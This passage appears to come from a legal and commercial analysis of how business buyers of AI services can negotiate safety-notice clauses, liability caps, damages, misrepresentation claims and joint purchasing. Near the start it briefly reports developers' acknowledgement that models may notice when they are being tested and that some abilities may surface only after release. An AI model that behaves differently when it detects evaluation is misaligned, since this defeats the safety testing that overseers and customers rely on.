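Another objection is that thresholds are scientific judgements. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also acknowledged that models may notice when someone is testing them, and that some abilities may go undetected until after release, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Developers also use different thresholds. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) notes that Meta's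 framework at the time called for safeguards only once a model had every capability needed for a threat scenario, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs.

A buyer can accept all of this, because it wants the developer's judgement, not a guarantee that it is correct. A doctor can tell a patient about a suspicious scan before anyone is sure what it shows. In return, the buyer should agree that the supplier isn't liable for an honest judgement that turns out to be wrong.

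A duty to report bad news may also discourage a developer from looking for it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI safety tests, but it must depend partly on how much a finding costs. For a supplier with 401 customers like the carrier, one day of fee relief comes to about $2.6 million. If every worrying result triggered that relief, a manager would have a strong reason to postpone the test. A contract can reduce the problem by making the supplier pay for failing to report and for actual loss of service, but not for a threshold crossing alone. It can also require the developer to run its tests on agreed dates and report any it skips. The supplier has a good case for leaving exploratory research out of these terms, because that work is voluntary.

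The supplier's lawyers may also worry that a notice can become evidence. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued five developers to block their development of AI models. The groups cited past warnings by the companies' own executives, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The contract can state that a notice is not an admission, but that term binds only the buyer, so others could still use the notice against the supplier. However, a supplier that warned its customers within a day has better evidence in its defence than one that kept quiet.

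### What buyers obtain in practice

No published survey seems to count how many buyers, by size or sector, obtain notice of threshold crossings, framework deviations or halts. The closest figures cover ordinary contract terms. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare AI vendors' contracts with online software contracts in general.

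| Term | AI vendors | Online software in general |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product follows its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack doesn't give a date for the data or the number of AI contracts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap in warranties is wide, which matters to a buyer that hopes to rely on a system card as documentation.

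Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) gives more recent figures, covering software contracts signed up to June 2026. In 96% of them, the general liability cap equalled the fees. Only 6.9% had a higher cap for particular claims, such as data breaches. The share with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year, mostly for extreme conduct such as fraud or gross negligence. Other contracts may vary more, because all of these began as Common Paper's own template and busy companies tend to leave a template unchanged.

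There is little evidence beyond lawyers' impressions on how a buyer's size affects the terms it gets. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (Shelkey, 2026) reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for performance warranties and audit rights. Vendors resist some of these, but Shelkey sees the balance slowly shifting toward buyers, at least where AI performs critical tasks. He gives no figures, and he represents companies in such deals. Among sectors, US federal agencies and European financial firms have the best terms on paper, largely because rules require them. Their contracts are therefore a poor guide to what a private buyer could win by negotiating.

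A single buyer's spending rarely gives it much power over a developer. The carrier's $2.4 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. But two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If either asked for a notice clause, Anthropic would have to take the request seriously.

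Competition helps smaller buyers more. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut prices, that no paid model has kept its lead for long, and that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. A carrier with a tested fallback can credibly threaten to leave. However, on the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many customers evidently pay more for the model they prefer, and suppliers know this. Moving to an open model could also leave the buyer with worse safety terms, because its developer has no obligation to notify anyone.

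The release of a new model is also a good time to negotiate. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. A supplier that depends on customers moving to each new model has a reason to listen when a customer says it won't move until the notice terms cover the new one.

When a supplier refuses a term, the buyer can ask for another that serves the same purpose. National Law Review suggests this approach for indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). A vendor that won't indemnify the customer for biased output may agree to bias detection measures or human review. Similarly, a supplier that won't promise notice of threshold crossings may let the buyer end the contract without a fee if the buyer learns of a crossing from another source. A clinic that spends $10,000 a year probably can't expect more than that right and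 an up-to-date list of models.

### A claim for a missed notice

Suppose the carrier did get its notice clause, and the supplier, which also built the model, installs a faulty update. The agents start refunding parcels that arrived safely and cancelling some good deliveries. Each day costs the carrier $150,000 in refunds and $50,000 in profit from retailers that take their parcels elsewhere. The refunds are spread too thinly to trip the carrier's circuit breaker. The supplier's staff suspect the fault on the first day and have 24 hours to warn the carrier, but their warning arrives 30 days late. The carrier then stops its agents at once, but the delay has already cost it 30 × $200,000, or $6 million.

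The carrier's claim is for the supplier's failure to give notice, and it has to prove several things to win. It may not be able to claim for the faulty update itself, because many suppliers make no promises about accuracy.

Evidence of what the supplier knew is in its test logs and internal messages. English and US courts can order a party to hand over relevant documents, but usually only once a claim has begun. The public learned when OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in because a parliament was asking, and a parcel carrier doesn't have a parliament's power to demand answers. The contract can require the supplier to keep its records and, if they are missing, treat the supplier as having known about the fault from the day it began.

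**The event required a notice.** If the clause covers only "material safety issues", the supplier could argue that wrong refunds are a quality problem. The wording of safety frameworks would not help the carrier much. Ayobami criticises terms such as "significant uplift" as too open to interpretation, and in a dispute each side could find an expert to support its reading. The sample clause makes the carrier's case much easier, because it needs to show only that the update was likely to alter a use listed in the contract. The parties can also name an independent expert in advance, who could decide any remaining technical questions within weeks.

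To prove that the supplier's silence caused the loss, the carrier has to show what it would have done with a timely warning. Its best evidence is a written plan and the records of its notice drills. If the carrier had left three earlier urgent notices unopened, the supplier would argue that a fourth would have made no difference. The supplier may also argue that the carrier should have noticed the refunds in its own accounts. A court that thought the carrier should have stopped its agents after ten days might cut the claim from $6 million to $2 million.

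Many contracts also let a party end the agreement for a breach only after notifying the other party and allowing time, often 30 days, to fix it. A supplier that has kept quiet for a month could then send the missing notice and claim to have cured the breach. The carrier could still claim damages, but it might lose its right to end the agreement. The contract should state that a late notice does not cure the failure to send it on time.

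Most suppliers exclude *indirect* or *consequential* loss. English courts have usually interpreted these words using *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), which allowed damages only for losses that arise naturally from a breach, or that both parties had in mind when they made the contract. An exclusion of indirect loss has traditionally removed the second kind. US courts draw the line between direct and indirect loss in different places, and many contracts exclude lost profits by name. The wrongful refunds probably count as direct loss, but the lost retailers are more doubtful. If the lost retailers count as indirect loss, the claim drops to $4.5 million. The parties can avoid this argument by listing in the contract the losses a late notice is likely to cause, including refunds, emergency staff and lost customers, and treating them as direct.

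The next term to negotiate is the general liability cap, which in the table is either one year's fees or three times that amount. The third row assumes that the supplier instead pays an agreed $50,000 for each day a notice is late. The last column assumes that the carrier has a 50% chance of proving an ordinary claim and spends $700,000 on the claim that it can't recover. For the agreed sum, the column assumes an 80% chance and costs of $100,000, because the carrier would have to prove the breach but not the loss.

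| Term | Recovery if the carrier wins | The same, with lost profits excluded | Average value before the case, without the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year cap | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $0.5 million |
| Threefold cap | $6 million | $4.5 million | $2.3 million |
| $50,000 per day | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

The threefold cap is $7.2 million, so it covers the whole loss. With a one-year cap, the carrier bears at least $3.6 million, and winning the argument about lost profits gains it nothing. The agreed sum looks smaller, but the carrier may even be better off with it. On these assumptions, the agreed sum would have to be $100,000 a day to match the threefold cap.

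A cap of one year's fees also weakens the supplier's incentive to send the notice. The carrier's loss reaches $2.4 million on the twelfth day of delay, and further delay adds nothing to what the supplier owes. An agreed sum for each day of delay would still give the supplier a reason to send the notice on day 13. If the cap counts only fees paid before the breach, and the carrier pays monthly, liability for a breach in the fifth month of the contract might be capped at $800,000.

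National Law Review recommends setting the liability cap's multiple of fees according to the sensitivity of the use. The carrier could ask for a higher cap only for late notices about unattended agents, as some contracts already have for data breaches. Common Paper's figures suggest that two or five times the fees would be a more familiar request than three.

Even a high cap protects the buyer only up to what the supplier can pay. Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Small vendors may run out of money much sooner, especially if one faulty model leads to claims from all their customers at once. The law firm Honigman points out that insurers are increasingly limiting or excluding AI losses, and asks what a vendor's indemnity is then worth. A buyer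 should ask for the vendor's insurance certificate and check the policy for an AI exclusion. Common Paper found that only 13% of contracts required any insurance.

Many contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private tribunal decides them. This can be faster than going to court, and it keeps customer records out of public view. But arbitrators often order the parties to exchange fewer documents than a court would, which hurts the side that has to prove what the other knew. Awards are also usually confidential, so other customers may not learn that the supplier hid a fault. If the buyer accepts arbitration, the clause should require the supplier to produce its safety records and let either party ask a court for an urgent order.

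### Remedies that do not depend on proving loss

Damages come late and depend on evidence that the supplier holds, so a buyer needs some remedies that a missed notice alone triggers.

The right to leave with a refund is the simplest remedy. If the carrier has paid for the year in advance and leaves after five months, it gets back $1.4 million without having to prove any loss. That payment doesn't make up for the wrongful refunds, and the right is worth little to a buyer that pays monthly or has no working fallback.

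An agreed sum for each day a notice is late needs careful drafting, because courts won't enforce a penalty. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the other side perform. In the companion case, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave. A buyer's interest in early warning is a strong legitimate interest. US courts generally ask whether the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. They may refuse to enforce a large sum if the late notice clearly did no harm.

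The carrier should therefore keep a written estimate of what a day's delay in notice could cost. If its estimates run from $20,000 to $250,000, an agreed daily sum of $50,000 is easy to defend. The same sum would be much harder to justify for late notice of a minor price change, so it should apply only to urgent events. The supplier will probably ask for a maximum, such as 30 days. Because an agreed sum often replaces ordinary damages for the same breach, the contract should say whether the carrier can claim further losses once that maximum is reached.

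Service credits are a weaker version of the same idea. Lawyers at a February 2026 roundtable held by the law firm Loeb agreed that negotiating service levels for accuracy was important, but said credits were often not a sufficient remedy for wrong model output. Contracts could instead require the vendor to retrain the model and correct the bad output. A customer of a shared model is unlikely to get retraining, but it could ask for help finding and reversing the affected refunds.

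A buyer can refuse to renew without paying legal fees, and many vendors will worry more about losing $2.4 million a year than about a legal claim. But 87% of the contracts in Common Paper's sample renewed automatically, and to prevent this a party usually had to object at least 30 days before the term ended. A supplier that delayed a warning by a month could keep a customer for another year. The contract should therefore reopen the period for objecting whenever a safety notice arrives late.

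A court can also order a supplier to do what it promised. Such orders are discretionary, and courts usually make them only where money would not be an adequate remedy. An order would come too late to secure the first warning, but it could require the supplier to hand over logs or keep a service running while the buyer moves to a replacement. A low cap on damages may help the buyer get an order. In *AB v CD* (2014), a contract excluded lost profits and limited damages, and the English Court of Appeal held that this could make damages inadequate and so justify a temporary order. But courts are reluctant to supervise a business from day to day, and a judge is unlikely to order a developer to keep running a model that it considers dangerous.

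### False statements about safety

If a supplier's false statement of fact led the buyer to make the contract, the buyer may also have a claim for misrepresentation under English law. It may be able to cancel the contract. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, it can also claim damages unless the supplier proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This can be easier than a claim for a missed notice because the burden of proving those grounds falls on the supplier, which has the test records.

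A supplier's safety statement has to be definite enough to be true or false. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems were safe, Hindustan Times reports. Because that is a statement of intention, a buyer who called it false would have to show that he didn't mean it. A statement such as "an outside laboratory tested this version in May, and it refused 91% of harmful requests" is a factual claim that someone can check.

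A federal court in California has already applied this distinction to a class action by investors over a software company's claims about its AI products. According to Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation*, the court dismissed the case because the statements were either predictions accompanied by warnings or vague optimism. A customer's claim would follow different rules from a securities case, but a supplier would probably use the same defence. It could also point to published warnings, such as Anthropic's statement that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Such general warnings should not excuse a false answer to a specific question.

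Safety answers go out of date quickly, so they may no longer be true by the end of a long purchase. If a supplier reports in March that its model has crossed no threshold but finds in April that it has, it should correct its answer before signing the contract in May. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), the court applied this principle to a doctor who sold his practice. He had stated its income truthfully in January, but most of the patients had left by the time the buyer signed in May. Silence alone is usually not enough for a claim, so it matters that the buyer asked the supplier about thresholds.

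Suppliers try to limit such claims with terms stating that the customer relied on nothing outside the contract. English courts enforce these terms only if they are reasonable, and a supplier can't use them to escape liability for its own fraud. Delaware law governed about three-quarters of Common Paper's contracts. In *ABRY Partners v F&W Acquisition* (2006), a Delaware court held that a company can't cap its liability for deliberate lies in the contract itself, but accepted that a buyer can sign away claims about statements made elsewhere. This gives customers another reason to attach the supplier's written answers to the contract.

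No court appears to have decided a business customer's claim that an AI supplier hid a safety event, though such claims may exist in confidential arbitrations. The public cases have different plaintiffs and aims. The closest is California's suit against OpenAI. A ruling on which of the company's safety assurances were specific enough to be false would help buyers, even though the plaintiff is a state. Documents from the case could also show OpenAI's customers that the company knew of a safety event earlier than it admitted.

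### Buying together and common standards

Buyers with little bargaining power on their own can ask for the same terms together. Tomei and colleagues argue that procurement standards can govern AI alongside regulation, because a supplier that wants the business has to meet them. The buyer can enforce the standards by taking its money elsewhere. Tomei and colleagues also want developers to describe their systems in a standard form, so that buyers, insurers and investors can compare them without being experts.

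Tomei and colleagues draw their evidence on procurement from other industries. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, imposes standards on suppliers abroad as well as at home. Walmart and Apple shape their suppliers' labour conditions and product quality. In the 1960s and 1970s, NASA's strict requirements for the Apollo programme improved the reliability of aerospace technology. These examples show that a dominant buyer can change how its suppliers work. But NASA was paying for equipment built to its own specification, whereas most AI buyers rent a model that already exists. Tomei and colleagues also acknowledge that the cost of meeting such standards can keep smaller suppliers out of the market.

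In a closer test, the US government obtained firm deadlines for notices in its AI clause, but only after suppliers had persuaded it to narrow the clause twice. Terms that forbid a vendor to train AI on the customer's data appeared in under 1% of Common Paper's contracts in 2024 and 14% in 2026. Customers achieved this without a purchasing group, apparently because many of them asked for the same thing. Notice terms might spread similarly, because a vendor can send one customer a notice, or keep that customer's data out of training, without changing the product for others. A demand to halt a shared model would be much harder to spread.

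Joint purchasing gives buyers more leverage over vendors than over the largest developers. Twelve carriers that each spend $2.4 million would together spend $28.8 million, which is still less than a thousandth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. A vendor with sales of $60 million would find it very hard to refuse the same group. The vendor might then press the developer to send it notices, since it couldn't keep its promises to the group without them.

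Competition law limits what such a group can do. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission accepts that joint purchasing can benefit consumers. It considers market power unlikely if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Twelve parcel carriers might buy a tiny share of the world's AI services and still deliver half of a country's parcels. Their arrangement could be lawful, but they would need a proper assessment first.

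A group that agrees only on wording runs less legal risk than one that agrees on suppliers or prices. It can publish a model notice clause, let anyone help draft it, and leave each member free to use it or not. Members shouldn't share their own prices or expansion plans in the process. They should also take legal advice before agreeing to boycott a supplier that rejects the clause, though each can decide for itself not to buy.

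A safety purpose doesn't automatically make an agreement between competitors lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protecting the public. A pending case may test this point for AI. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. The suit concerns sellers who allegedly agreed to offer customers less, so it doesn't threaten a common notice form. But if developers met to design such a form, they would be wise to discuss what a notice should contain and not their release dates.
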